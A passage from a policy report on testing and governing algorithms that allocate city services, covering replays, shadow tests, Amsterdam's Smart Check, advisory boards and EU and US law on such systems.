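| Total gain for 100 households living on $30,000 | $80,000 | $40,000 |
| Sum with equal weights | $120,000 | $100,000 |
| Sum if the poorer households count three times as much | $200,000 | $220,000 |

Plan B is better if a dollar for the poorer households counts more than twice as much.

People disagree about who should set the weights. Kasy and Abebe treat this as a question of power, since what an algorithm maximizes is closely tied to who controls it and its data. They also suggest working backward from actual decisions to the weights that would justify them. A city that knows these figures and chooses Plan A is implicitly treating a dollar for a poor household as worth less than two dollars for a richer one. Leaving out the weights is also a choice, because it gives everyone a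 weight of one.

An analyst has no special authority to decide how much weight a poor family's rent should get. A city council does, but the people a system serves worst may be a small minority of the city's voters. The auditor can at least report the weight at which the answer changes, which is two in this example, so that officials have to defend their choice in public. The weights still don't help people whose poverty the city hasn't recorded.

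### Replaying past cases

A replay applies the new rule to past cases and checks what happened to the people it would have chosen. Vajiac, Frey and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance*, did this in Allegheny County, where tenants have to apply for help with rent and wait their turn. The county can help about 100 people a month, so for each of a series of past dates, the researchers had models pick 100 people from everyone facing eviction. They then checked who used homelessness services within a year.

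| Rule | Share of the 100 who became homeless | Share of all who became homeless whom the rule found |
|---|---|---|
| Best models | 20% | 22% |
| Most recent past homelessness | 15% | 17% |
| Longest wait since an eviction order | 3% | 3% |
| Random choice | 2% | 2% |

The rule based on the longest wait represents the county's current queue. The models did much better than this rule, but sorting tenants in a spreadsheet by when they were last homeless would have achieved most of the same improvement. A city that compares a model only with its current procedure may pay for machine learning when a better rule of thumb would do nearly as well.

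A replay can also be unfair if it accidentally uses information the city didn't have on the day of the decision. In an early version, one of the strongest predictors of homelessness was whether the county had to estimate a tenant's age. Services updated the age field whenever they saw someone, so the field partly revealed who had gone on to seek help.

As in Los Angeles, some people in the data may look low-risk only because they got housing. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026), which describes an update to the county's housing score, deals with this by training only on people who did not get housing and giving more weight to those who resembled people who did. The usual formula is:

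weight = 1 ÷ (1 − chance of getting housing)

If half of a group of similar people got housing, each person who did not get it counts twice. This weighting works only if the records include the reasons staff chose one person over another.

A replay can't show how people would react to the new rule, because everyone in the data was reacting to the old one. If tenants learn that a shelter stay improves their chance of rent relief, some might enter a shelter to qualify. Simulations can explore such reactions, and they can be useful without an exact forecast. In the method of She and colleagues, developers list what they don't know about how people will respond, then simulate many combinations to find which unknowns matter most for fairness. But a short simulation can mislead. In the Baltimore simulation, one method looked better at first, but its advantage later disappeared.

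### Looking within the totals

Of the tenants who became homeless in the rent relief replay, one of the best models identified Black tenants at 1.34 times the rate of White tenants. The researchers wanted a higher rate for Black tenants because Black residents are at much higher risk of homelessness. The model identified women at 0.9 times the rate of men. The largest gap was by history of homelessness. The model identified 55% of the people who had been homeless before but only 4% of those who became homeless for the first time, who made up about half of the total.

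The existing procedure has the opposite pattern. In one group of tenants, more than 80% of those who received help had never been homeless. Switching to the model would therefore move money away from people about to lose a home for the first time. That may be the right choice, but an audit by race and gender alone would not have revealed this shift.

Combinations of groups can matter as much. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited Barcelona's public employment agency, whose staff use commercial software to search for candidates and draw up shortlists for employers. Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlists were less equal:

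| Share of candidates shortlisted | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs paying under €15,000 | 9.5% | 9.4% |
| Jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% |
| Full-time jobs | 9.0% | 11.9% |
| Candidates aged 46 to 55 | 10.4% | 13.3% |

The agency's records included no one aged 55 or over, although people that age make up 15.6% of the city's labor force. Galdón-Clavell found this by comparing the records with a labor survey, since no comparison within the records could have shown it. The audit couldn't establish whether older people had never registered, searches had excluded them, or someone had removed their records.

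The audit also couldn't establish whether the software, the staff or the employers caused the other gaps. The data didn't include qualifications or experience, and 24% of the records didn't list gender. Each record pairs a candidate with a vacancy, so one person can appear many times, which may make the results look more certain than they are.

From 2017 to 2022, the gap in shortlisting rates between women and men shrank from 6.5 percentage points to 1.3. Shortlisting rates also halved for everyone, which alone would have reduced the gap to about 3.3 points. So women's relative chances probably improved, but by less than the change in the gap suggests.

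Testing every combination produces false alarms. An auditor who tests 20 groups at the usual 5% level should expect about one significant gap even if the system treats everyone equally. It is better to choose the main comparisons in advance, based on the harm, and treat any other gap as a reason to collect more data.

### Old score against new score

Before Allegheny County switched to an updated version of its housing score, it calculated who would rank highest under the old and new versions. The new version adds the risk of future homelessness, which makes up half of the score. The share of women would fall from 30% to 23% among single adults with the top score, and from 83% to 71% among high-scoring families.

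The county attributes this to men's higher risk, since 38% of men and 26% of women became homeless within a year. It concluded that the update "does not substantially shift the allocation of resources". That is hard to accept for women, because if 100 top-scoring single adults got housing, 23 would be women instead of 30. The shift may still be fair if men really are at higher risk. But the county counts people as homeless only if they use a shelter or have contact with street outreach. A woman who stays with a violent partner because she has nowhere else to go isn't counted, so the county would need other evidence about women like her before concluding that the new ranking is right.

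### What a shadow test adds

On September 1, 2022, Vajiac and colleagues used their model to list 100 tenants at risk, while the county went on distributing rent relief as before. Over the next year, 22 of the 100 used homelessness services, close to the 20% in the replay. This is reassuring because live data, unlike replayed data, can't contain information from the future. Only 12 people on the list received rent relief, and 17 became homeless without asking for help or getting any.

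With 100 people, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 15% to 31%, and the list is far too small to compare results for combinations of groups. A quick test may also cover only some outcomes. When the county tried its updated housing score on assessments from March to May 2025, it could check jail bookings and homelessness within two weeks, but not hospital stays or emergency visits, because medical claims take months to arrive.

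A shadow test doesn't show whether the help works, since nobody gets help based on its predictions. According to Harvard's Data-Smart City Solutions, later piloting in Allegheny suggested that people at the highest risk probably need more than money, while families with children can often stay housed with financial aid. So the people most likely to become homeless may not be the right people to give rent relief, even if the model identifies them perfectly.

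Vajiac and colleagues planned a randomized trial to find out, but hesitated to refuse people who would otherwise have received help. One alternative is to compare people who happen to call when money is available with people who call when it has run out. In Chicago, the first group was 76% less likely than the second to become homeless over the next six months.

A shadow test also can't show what staff will do once they see the scores. In the child protection trial by Grimon and Mills, teams consulted the score in at least 73% of decisions, and fewer children ended up in the hospital with injuries. The teams did not investigate high-scoring children more often, though a shadow test would probably have suggested that the benefit would come from doing so. Having the score seems to have let them concentrate on other information, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances. In another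 agency, staff might follow a wrong score against their own judgment, and a shadow test would miss that too. *Access Denied* (2025) argues that comparing a model's output across groups is only the first step, and that auditors also need to see how predictions influence final decisions.

### Setting stopping rules in advance

*MetaRoute-Bench* (2026), a paper on software that assigns tasks to AI workflows, recommends a gradual rollout that would also suit city services. After a replay and a shadow test, the new system handles only low-risk cases, with the old method and human staff as a fallback. The next step is a randomized comparison or a stepped-wedge design, in which offices switch to the new system at different times and those still waiting serve as the comparison. Amsterdam had no such comparison when Smart Check replaced the caseworkers' screening during its pilot.

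The paper also recommends setting the acceptance criteria before testing, because people who have spent years on a project can otherwise find a reason to continue. A useful rule includes a numerical threshold, a minimum amount of data and the name of someone with the power to stop the system. For rent relief, the rule might be that the county returns to the old procedure if, after 300 decisions, the new one has reached less than 80% as many first-time homeless tenants as the old one did.

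Strict rules for pausing a system will sometimes stop a fair one by chance, particularly in a small pilot. Frequent checking makes this more likely. If an auditor tests the accumulated results ten times at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. But a rule that requires statistical significance will rarely protect a small group. A city can instead pause when a gap looks large, read the individual files, and restart only if it finds an innocent explanation in them. For severe harm, such as wrongly stopping someone's only income, one confirmed case may be enough to justify a pause.

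### Whether audits change decisions

Public examples of successful audits before launch are hard to find. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) explains that agencies often fix the problems an audit finds before anyone outside hears of them. Most public cases therefore involve systems already in use, which probably makes audits look less effective than they are.

Sweden's social insurance agency began scoring claimants in 2013, and used the scores to choose which parents to check for fraud when they claimed benefits for staying home with a sick child. According to Lighthouse Reports (2024), the agency's supervisory body concluded in 2018 that the algorithm did not treat applicants equally, but the agency rejected the finding. The agency later introduced its own fairness procedure, but Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* found that this procedure still allowed broad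 discrimination. In November 2024, journalists reported that the system disproportionately and wrongly flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, low earners and people without degrees.

The data protection authority, IMY, opened an inspection in June 2025. In September the welfare agency replied that it had stopped using the risk profile just over a month earlier. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* quotes the agency as saying that it wanted to assess whether the profile complied with the EU's new AI law, and that it now receives absence data from employers. The inspection may have sped up the decision. The 2018 audit wasn't enough to stop the system, which ran for another seven years.

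*Can AI be Auditable?* reports that outside audits of an algorithm used to check student grants in the Netherlands led to redress for the people affected. In the United Kingdom, the welfare department's own assessment in February 2024 found statistically significant disparities in a model that vetted Universal Credit payments, for every protected characteristic it analyzed. A freedom of information request made the findings public. Such disparities don't prove bias, since base rates may differ, but officials should check whether the extra referrals were justified.

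Requiring audits doesn't guarantee that they are useful. New York City requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools. Galdón-Clavell cites a study of 391 employers in which only 5% had posted an audit, and nearly all the posted audits reported acceptable ratios between groups. Employers with bad results may have withheld them. The tests may also have been too narrow, since Barcelona's overall hiring figures would have passed them too.

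Many agencies do little to look for discrimination. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Neglected preventive work to counteract ethnic discrimination in decision making* (2026) examined seven agencies, including the police, the tax agency and the social insurance agency, and called on the government to make sure these agencies take responsibility for preventing discrimination.

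## Giving affected people a say in the design

An audit can test only for harms the auditors have thought of, and people who live with a system often know of others. Someone the CESTTRR researchers interviewed in Los Angeles explained that people who have just moved into a shelter may still be in shock from the place they left, and may hold back painful details without realizing it. The database has no field for this, so their low scores look the same as those of people who needed little help.

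Affected people can also reject a system's target. A woman who sleeps in her car might ask why a night in jail counts as harm when an assault she never reported does not. And they can refuse the system altogether, because whether a city should score people at all can't be decided by measuring error rates.

Affected people can't replace statistics, though. Nobody could have learned from personal experience that the VI-SPDAT was more likely to overlook Black clients in danger than White clients in danger. Detecting that difference required linking tens of thousands of assessments to county records.

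### How much power each form gives

Forms of representation differ mainly in what the city can still do after people object.

| Form | What affected people can do | What the city can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Comment on a plan | Ignore the comments |
| Advisory board | Give advice the city has to consider | Reject the advice |
| Joint design | Write or change parts of the system | Decide which parts are open to change |
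| Vote on weights | Set how much each factor counts | Choose who votes, and on what |
| Veto | Stop the system | Keep the old procedure or propose another system |

People's influence on a design depends on when they are consulted as well as on their formal power. People who can only comment on a plan, but do so before the city picks a target, may change more than a board that later votes on the wording of a question.

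### The Los Angeles advisory board

The project that revised the VI-SPDAT combined an advisory board with joint design. A group of funders, a research institute and LAHSA had already set its goals: to improve the questions, how staff asked them and how the answers were used. In August 2020 the researchers emailed an application to 57 service providers and people who had been homeless. Of these, 47 applied, and the final board had 20 members.

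The researchers gave priority to people who had been homeless or belonged to marginalized groups, and they looked for people of different ages from different parts of the county. About 73% of the members had been homeless and 59% worked for homelessness services, so at least 32% were in both groups. More than three-quarters belonged to racial or ethnic minorities, and 14% were transgender.

A separate planning group of about 15 people, mostly officials and funders, met about four times a year. It guided the decision to start with the questionnaire for single adults and asked for the analysis of a possible cutoff.

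In June 2021 the researchers discussed with the board what the new tool should predict. They explained the strengths and weaknesses of several options, and the two groups helped to choose the adverse events, such as emergency visits, jail bookings and deaths. The most important limit on the board's influence was probably that every option came from records county agencies already held, so the board couldn't make the tool predict an assault that nobody had reported.

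The board had more power over the questions. It and the planning group had the questionnaire expanded from the algorithm's nine questions to 19. But they didn't restore the question about avoiding help when sick, even though most of the board's members had been homeless.

In the summer of 2021, members spent five 90-minute sessions looking for questions that were unclear, unfair or likely to bring back trauma. They then rewrote the worst ones and voted online to choose between versions. The researchers tested the winning versions in role-plays with members and kept revising them until everyone agreed. The final questionnaire tells people that they will not be punished for saying yes to a question about drinking or drugs.

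Members also worked on how to conduct the interview. Members from service providers interviewed members who had been homeless while the researchers watched. Under the resulting instructions, case managers should ask whether a client would prefer a different interviewer and check how the client is doing after a difficult question.

In the first round of the pilot, 18 case managers from nine agencies each tried the questionnaire with two clients. When the researchers presented the results, their community partners asked them to include more Black people, people over 65, and transgender or gender-nonconforming people. The researchers added 13 clients, for a total of 49. A question about housing for people with HIV still confused clients, so the board rewrote it to explain why the interviewer was asking.

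Of the 30 clients who remembered taking the VI-SPDAT, just over half thought the new version was better. One case manager learned new things about two clients they had already worked with for more than a year. These results are encouraging, but the case managers recruited people who were already their clients, so the pilot couldn't show how the questions would work with someone who distrusts every agency in the city.

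### What the board did not decide

CESTTRR stresses that fairly identifying the most vulnerable people doesn't guarantee that housing is allocated fairly. It leaves the rules for who gets an apartment to local policymakers and their community partners, not to the board.

One open choice is whether each racial group should have the same chance of getting housing or the same chance of leaving homelessness. A city usually can't achieve both. Suppose a city has 40 apartments for two groups of 100 people each. Without an apartment, 30% of group A and 20% of group B leave homelessness, and an apartment raises anyone's chance by 50 percentage points.

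| Rule | Apartments for A | Apartments for B | People in A who leave homelessness | People in B who leave homelessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of housing | 20 | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| Equal outcomes | 10 | 30 | 35 | 35 |

Under either rule, 70 people leave homelessness, so efficiency is no basis for choosing between the rules. Johnston and colleagues showed 13 Los Angeles policymakers one AI matching policy of each kind. The policymakers directly influence the area's housing rules, and some had been homeless. They welcomed the idea of such a tool if its designers were careful and people remained involved in the decisions, but they disagreed on how it should work.

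### Letting people's own models vote

A city could put choices like this to a vote. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a voting system built with a nonprofit whose volunteers deliver donated food. Donors, volunteers, staff and organizations that received the food each helped build a model of their own priorities, for example by choosing between two possible recipients. For each donation, every model ranked the possible recipients, and the system combined the rankings.

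It did this with a Borda count, which gives zero points for last place and one more point for each place above it. In this invented example, three models vote on where to send a load of bread:

| Food pantry | Volunteer's model | Pantry manager's model | Staff member's model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| In the poorest area | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Longest without a delivery | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

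The pantry in the poorest area wins. But if four volunteers with the same priorities had taken part instead of one, the nearest pantry would have won 8 points to 7. Whoever decides how many people from each group vote, or how much each group's votes count, therefore keeps a lot of power.

The method shows where people disagree and gives them influence over thousands of small decisions they could never discuss one by one. For homeless services, though, the models could rank only people the city knows about, using only the facts it has on file.

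### Amsterdam's council of benefit recipients

Amsterdam's benefit recipients had an official voice through the Participation Council, which asked the city to stop Smart Check. The council had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. Under the municipality's rules, the city's executive had to consider the council's advice but did not have to follow it (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2015).

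City employees presented Smart Check to the council in the fall of 2021. Two more meetings failed to persuade its members, and in March 2022 they advised the city to end the experiment. According to the city's own account on openresearch.amsterdam, they had three objections:

- Treating age and some other characteristics as risk factors for fraud was discriminatory.
- Processing so much personal data to find a small number of irregularities was disproportionate.
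- The city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

In response, the city removed age, reduced the number of variables and took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly, but it went ahead with the project. The City of Amsterdam argued in the algorithm register that the model treated most groups more equally than the existing process did and would lead to fewer unnecessary investigations. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told journalists that he doubted the whole council would ever have supported the idea, according to an article republished by the Pulitzer Center. He thought there was too much emotion in the group and that members feared another scandal.

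Two months after the council's advice, the city's first test showed that the model was biased against migrants and men. The city reweighted the data and continued. Its data protection officer, a municipal commission on personal data and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. The elected city council learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month it was due to start. City council member Elisabeth IJmker felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to vote.

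In early November 2023, after the pilot, Hans de Zwart formally recommended ending the project. The responsible city official stopped it later that month because he could not rule out discrimination, and the elected council agreed the following April.

The two sides disagreed partly because they compared Smart Check with different alternatives. The city compared it with caseworkers, who often sent people to investigators without cause. The benefit recipients compared it with the less suspicious welfare office they wanted. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said they had always considered the existing process discriminatory too. She and other advocates wanted the city to work on the rising cost of living, the paperwork recipients face whenever their circumstances change, and officials' distrust.

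Members of the Participation Council had worried about discrimination before the city's own test found it, while the expert bodies approved the project. The pilot's failure doesn't prove that the council was right about everything, since its argument about fundamental rights would have applied to an accurate and unbiased model too.

With a veto, the Participation Council could have stopped Smart Check before it was used on any real applicant. That would have prevented a new harm, but caseworkers would have carried on as before, with biases of their own. A weaker power might have worked better, such as letting the Participation Council's objection pause the project until the elected council had voted on it.

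### What people say in interviews

Interviews can reach people who would never join a board. In *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI Used in Homeless Services*, Kuo, Shen and colleagues (2023) studied a housing score already in use that relied on government records. They explained the system with unfinished comic strips, then asked unhoused people, county workers and service providers for criticism and ideas. Participants questioned the score's purpose, model design, data and use by staff. People without technical training can therefore criticize the design itself, although a system's purpose is harder to change once a county has started using it.

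People also need to know how a system works before they can criticize it. Johnston and colleagues report that Los Angeles withholds some information about housing matches from clients, partly to manage their expectations and partly to stop them from gaming the process. The clients CESTTRR interviewed wanted to know more about the purpose of the assessment, the help available and what would happen next.

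The worry about gaming is reasonable, since anyone who knows which answers earn points can give them. But some case managers already knew how to raise scores, so secrecy mainly disadvantaged clients whose case managers didn't know the rules or didn't bend them. The AI policy the researchers showed policymakers would instead put clients in queues and let them find out their place.

Even when people have the same information, they may want to use it for different purposes. For *Evidence of What, for Whom?*, Ziosi and Pruss (2024) interviewed 18 people from community organizations, universities and the public sector about a crime prediction algorithm for Chicago that no police force had yet used. Its developers had found that when crime rose in wealthier neighborhoods, arrests rose too, while in poorer neighborhoods, arrests fell without a corresponding fall in crime.

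The developers saw this as a reason to distribute patrols according to need. Some of the people interviewed agreed, while others saw it as evidence against using such algorithms in policing at all. Some wanted to shift attention from policing to repairing families and communities. Some of the more powerful participants used the finding to defend their own authority. People with personal experience of the criminal justice system blamed the system as a whole for the bias.

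Ziosi and Pruss contacted 62 people to get these 18 interviews, and only two participants were what they call "system-impacted", so the study can't show how common each view is in Chicago. It does show that measuring a bias doesn't settle how to fix it. One resident could read the finding as a case for more police in poor neighborhoods and another as a case for fewer. Ziosi and Pruss would put the interests of communities affected by incarceration first, but members of those communities can also disagree with one another.

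### Who is missing from the board

People missing from a database are often missing from advisory boards too. The Los Angeles board recruited by email and met online, which would exclude most people who sleep in doorways and have no phone. In the Netherlands, the National Ombudsman found that several municipalities had no council for benefit recipients, although the law required them to involve recipients, and that few recipients knew about the councils that did exist (article on the ombudsman's report, reprinted in MBR 2023, advice to the municipality of Ridderkerk).

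Choosing members at random would not solve this. If a group makes up 2% of clients, a random board of 20 has a 67% chance of including no one from that group. A city can reserve seats for small groups or give them boards of their own. CESTTRR recommends separate boards for several groups, including young people, families, Spanish speakers, Native Americans and survivors of domestic violence.

A city can also go to people who don't come to meetings. It could pay outreach workers to ask 50 people who avoid its offices a few questions about the design, and pay those people for their time. At $60 each, the amount pilot clients received in Los Angeles, this would cost $3,000 plus the workers' wages. It still wouldn't reach people the outreach workers never meet.

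Another objection is that board members can't speak for everyone in their group. Someone who moved into an apartment five years ago may see the questionnaire differently from someone still on the street. Members who work for a service provider may also hesitate to criticize an agency that funds it.

A board can be useful without being representative, though the city shouldn't treat its vote as a survey of homeless people. If one member says that people hide their drug use from the staff of a particular shelter, the city can compare answers about drug use there with answers elsewhere. The claim can be true even if no other member has heard of it. Choices about values can't be checked this way, so elected officials should make them in public, after hearing the board's majority and minority views.

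### When the city has already decided

Participation can also lend legitimacy to a decision the city has already made. In its account of Smart Check on openresearch.amsterdam, the city concludes that citizen participation played a "crucial role" in the development phase. The Participation Council's criticism did change the model, and the city reports that the council wanted the project to stop. But the city adopted the suggestions that made the model easier to defend and rejected the advice to abandon it. The city also says the model appeared to perform better than the old method, which conflicts with the journalists' findings about the pilot.

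Gemeente Amsterdam (2024) abolished the Participation Council in January 2024, stating that an evaluation had found the arrangement was not working properly. The decision doesn't mention Smart Check. A year later, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) created a new advisory board with six to twelve members.

The new board gets more practical help than many such groups, because city staff will explain policies to members and write up their advice. The city aims to divide the seats equally between benefit recipients and organizations that represent them. But the board has no veto. The executive appoints its members and must consider their advice only if it arrives on time. Members normally have six weeks to respond, which is a short time to understand a statistical model.

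Former members of the Participation Council can't join the new board. The stated reason is to give other people a turn, but the rule also excludes those with the most experience questioning an algorithm. Later in 2025, Gemeente Amsterdam (2025) opened membership to people who, in the executive's judgment, have relevant experience, expertise or ties to benefit recipients. This makes the seats easier to fill but gives the executive more influence over who speaks for recipients.

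A city can make participation harder to misuse by asking whether to build a system before it spends money on one, and by publishing an answer to every objection. The ordinance for Amsterdam's new board doesn't itself require such answers. For Smart Check, they might have looked like this invented example:

| Objection | City's published answer |
|---|---|
| Using age as a risk factor is discriminatory | Accepted. We have removed age. |
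| The data use is disproportionate | Rejected. We expect fewer investigations, and will stop if the model flags more people than caseworkers do. |
| There is no democratic control | Accepted. We will wait for the elected council to vote. |

The second answer would have committed the city to a test that the Participation Council could check. In the pilot, the model flagged more people, so under its published rule the city would have had to stop.

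## What the law requires before a system is used

In December 2026, a European city can still start using a welfare fraud score without testing how its errors differ between groups. An EU law will require some of this testing, but that part doesn't apply until December 2027. American cities have no general federal duty to do such testing, and the risk of a lawsuit or federal investigation, which used to encourage it, has shrunk.

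To catch the harms described in this report, a rule would have to cover simple point scores as well as machine learning, require results by group and information about people missing from the data, and provide a way to stop a launch.

### Europe's list of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest requirements for permitted systems to a list of "high-risk" uses. The list (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Annex III*) includes AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce or reclaim them. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives examples such as flagging benefit applications for fraud checks, ranking applicants for social housing and dividing up scarce hours of home care. Flagging an application is high-risk even if a caseworker then takes over, because the flag itself can delay or suspend a benefit.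 A system like Amsterdam's Smart Check would therefore be high-risk.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), a tool that only identifies people who may need preventive care is not high-risk, but one that also checks whether they are eligible is. The list of high-risk uses includes software that prioritizes emergency calls, but does not clearly cover software that ranks potholes or complaints about cold apartments. The guidelines were still open to comment in May, so these details may change.

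The Act may not cover simple scores. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) confirm that the Act applies only to systems that meet its definition of AI. A questionnaire whose points people chose by hand, like the VI-SPDAT, almost certainly doesn't meet that definition. A short formula that an analyst fitted to data is harder to classify. Reed Smith's *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system* lists linear and logistic regression, two standard statistical methods, among the examples in the excluded categories.

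*AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), objects that the guidelines also exclude systems whose performance a basic statistical rule could match. This is a serious gap for city services, because a city can deny someone an apartment based on a simple score as easily as a complex one. The exclusion also gives a city a reason to choose a simpler method just to avoid the rules.

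### Dates after the 2026 amendment

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) made the delay law in July 2026. The reason given in the regulation is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What applies to city allocation systems |
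|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on certain uses, including some social scoring and crime prediction |
| July 27, 2026 | Wider permission to use sensitive data to check for bias |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties for new high-risk systems |
| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for public authorities' older high-risk systems |

A system counts as older if it was on the market or in use before December 2, 2027, and its design hasn't changed significantly since. The extension also covers later copies of the same model, so a city could apparently buy an unchanged older product in 2029 and have until August 2030 to comply.

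### The fundamental rights impact assessment

From December 2027, a public body will have to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's rights before first using it. The European Commission's *Article 27* page lists what the assessment must cover. The city must describe how, how often and for how long it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect and what specific harms they face. It must also explain how people will oversee the system and what the city will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain.

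The assessment doesn't have to include any error rates. A city planning to rank people for home care could correctly write that the system may overlook people with dementia, promise a complaints line, and launch without measuring how many people the system overlooks. The city would then be relying on complaints from the people least likely to call. It has to send the assessment's results to the national authority that enforces the Act, but Article 27 doesn't require it to wait for approval.

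The Act requires more of providers, the organizations that develop or sell a system. A city that builds its own system is both a provider and a user. Article 10 requires providers to look for biases that could lead to discrimination, identify gaps in the data, and use data that is sufficiently representative of the people the system is for. Article 13 requires them to include the system's performance for specific groups in its instructions "when appropriate".

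These are the Act's most useful provisions for finding people whom the data records poorly, but a provider could interpret them narrowly. For example, data on past applicants may represent those applicants well but leave out everyone who was too afraid to apply. Providers of benefits systems will also check their own compliance, because biometric systems are currently the only ones on the high-risk list that may need an outside assessor. National authorities can intervene later, and equality bodies can obtain a system's documentation through those authorities.

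European data protection law tightly restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, health and sexual orientation. Providers of high-risk AI systems already had an exception for checking bias, and the 2026 amendment extends it to the organizations that use those systems and to other AI systems. The exception applies where a check is strictly necessary, and it specifically mentions systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, as in the feedback loop in predictive policing.

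To use sensitive data to check for bias, a city must show that anonymous or synthetic data wouldn't be enough. It must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias, if not sooner, and can't give other parties access to it. An outside auditor could still work as the journalists did in Amsterdam, by sending code to the city and receiving only totals. But the amendment explicitly creates no duty for users of high-risk systems to check for bias, so a city that prefers not to know whether its system is biased doesn't have to use this permission.

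### What Europe already bans

The Act's ban on social scoring already limits fraud scores. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* gives the example of a welfare agency that predicts fraud from a spouse's nationality, an internet connection or behavior on social media as a prohibited practice. An agency can use lawfully collected data that is relevant to the benefit. Having a human make the final decision doesn't avoid the ban if the score plays a sufficiently important role. Singling people out for extra inspections can count as unfavorable treatment.

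This mainly controls which data goes into a score and how harshly an agency treats people based on that score. It does little about a score that uses relevant data badly. Smart Check used information such as assets and earlier benefits, so it would probably have passed, even though it made more errors for some groups than for others.

The Act also bans AI that relies solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics to predict whether a person will commit a crime. A police force can't, for example, use AI to score residents' risk of offending from their place of birth, debts and number of children. Adding a token fact about someone's behavior wouldn't make this legal, because the European Commission requires any other evidence to be "real, substantial and meaningful". The police may still use AI to support a human assessment that is already based on verifiable facts linked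 to a crime.

The ban doesn't cover ordinary crime maps. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission excludes predictions about places unless police use the location data to profile a person. The law enforcement entries on the high-risk list also refer to people and groups, not places. A system like PredPol could therefore send patrols to the same neighborhoods every day without falling under the ban or the high-risk rules. The Commission must consider changes to the list of bans and the high-risk list every year, according to a Council of the EU document, so it could propose adding place forecasts.

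### What Amsterdam's register leaves out

Residents can at least learn from a public register that a system exists. The City of Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check describes the system's purpose, the kinds of data it used and the staff who reviewed its output. It links to the data protection assessment and lists several other assessments, including one on human rights.

In the entry, the city claims that the model treats most groups more equally than the existing process and is better than staff at choosing applications to investigate. The 2023 pilot contradicted the second claim and cast serious doubt on the first. Both claims are still in the entry, which the city last changed in September 2025, almost two years after it ended the project. The entry marks the system as "out of use" but doesn't give the pilot's results or the reason for stopping, and it still says that a decision will be made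 once the pilot is complete.

A resident who read only the register could reasonably conclude that the city had abandoned a fair and accurate tool. The entry contains no error rates by group, so the resident couldn't check the claims. A register would be more useful if cities had to add dated results of each test and correct claims that turned out to be wrong.

### Unequal effects without intent

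The main American rule against these harms is disparate-impact liability. Hartz, Henthorne and colleagues (2025), in *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI*, define it as holding an organization liable for a policy's disproportionate effect on a group, even without evidence of intentional discrimination. The rule doesn't depend on the technology used, so it can apply to a paper form as well as to software.

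Suppose a housing program requires a Social Security card at the first interview, and this excludes 30% of eligible Black applicants and 15% of eligible White applicants. In a typical case, challengers first have to show that the rule causes this gap. The program then has to show that the rule serves a legitimate need. The challengers can still win if a less discriminatory rule, such as letting applicants bring the card later, would serve that need.

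This doesn't directly require a test before launch, but it gives a city a good reason to run one and to compare alternatives. It offers less protection to people missing from the data, because challengers need evidence of an unequal effect, which is much harder to prove if the city doesn't record the relevant characteristic. Many US homelessness databases, for example, no longer record gender identity.

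The federal government has been withdrawing from this approach since April 23, 2025, when President Trump issued Executive Order 14281. The order aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree" possible, as quoted in McGuireWoods' *DOJ Promulgates Final Rule Removing Disparate Impact Regulations Under Title VI* (2025). It also told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority and reevaluate existing ones, according to Thompson Coburn's *DOJ drops disparate impact liability from Title VI*.

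In December 2025 the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its rules under Title VI, the law against discrimination based on race, color or national origin in federally funded programs. It argued that the change fits the law's original meaning, avoids constitutional problems and reduces compliance costs. The Department of Transportation has since made the same change to its rules.

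This matters for cities because most receive federal money and because private citizens can't sue to enforce Title VI's disparate-impact rules. The Supreme Court ruled out such suits in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), which left enforcement to the federal agencies. Intentional discrimination is still illegal, but it rarely explains a skewed target or a missing complaint.

Housing has stronger protection. In January, HUD (2026) proposed removing its 2013 disparate-impact regulations under the Fair Housing Act, and the rule was still a proposal in late April, according to *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* (Lehman, 2026). Even a final rule wouldn't end disparate-impact liability, because court precedent recognizes it (Nixon Peabody, *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations*, 2026). The law firm advises housing providers to keep checking their policies for discriminatory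 effects. But tenants and applicants may have to rely more on private lawsuits, because HUD now gives priority to claims of intentional discrimination, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*.

### American rules on public use of AI

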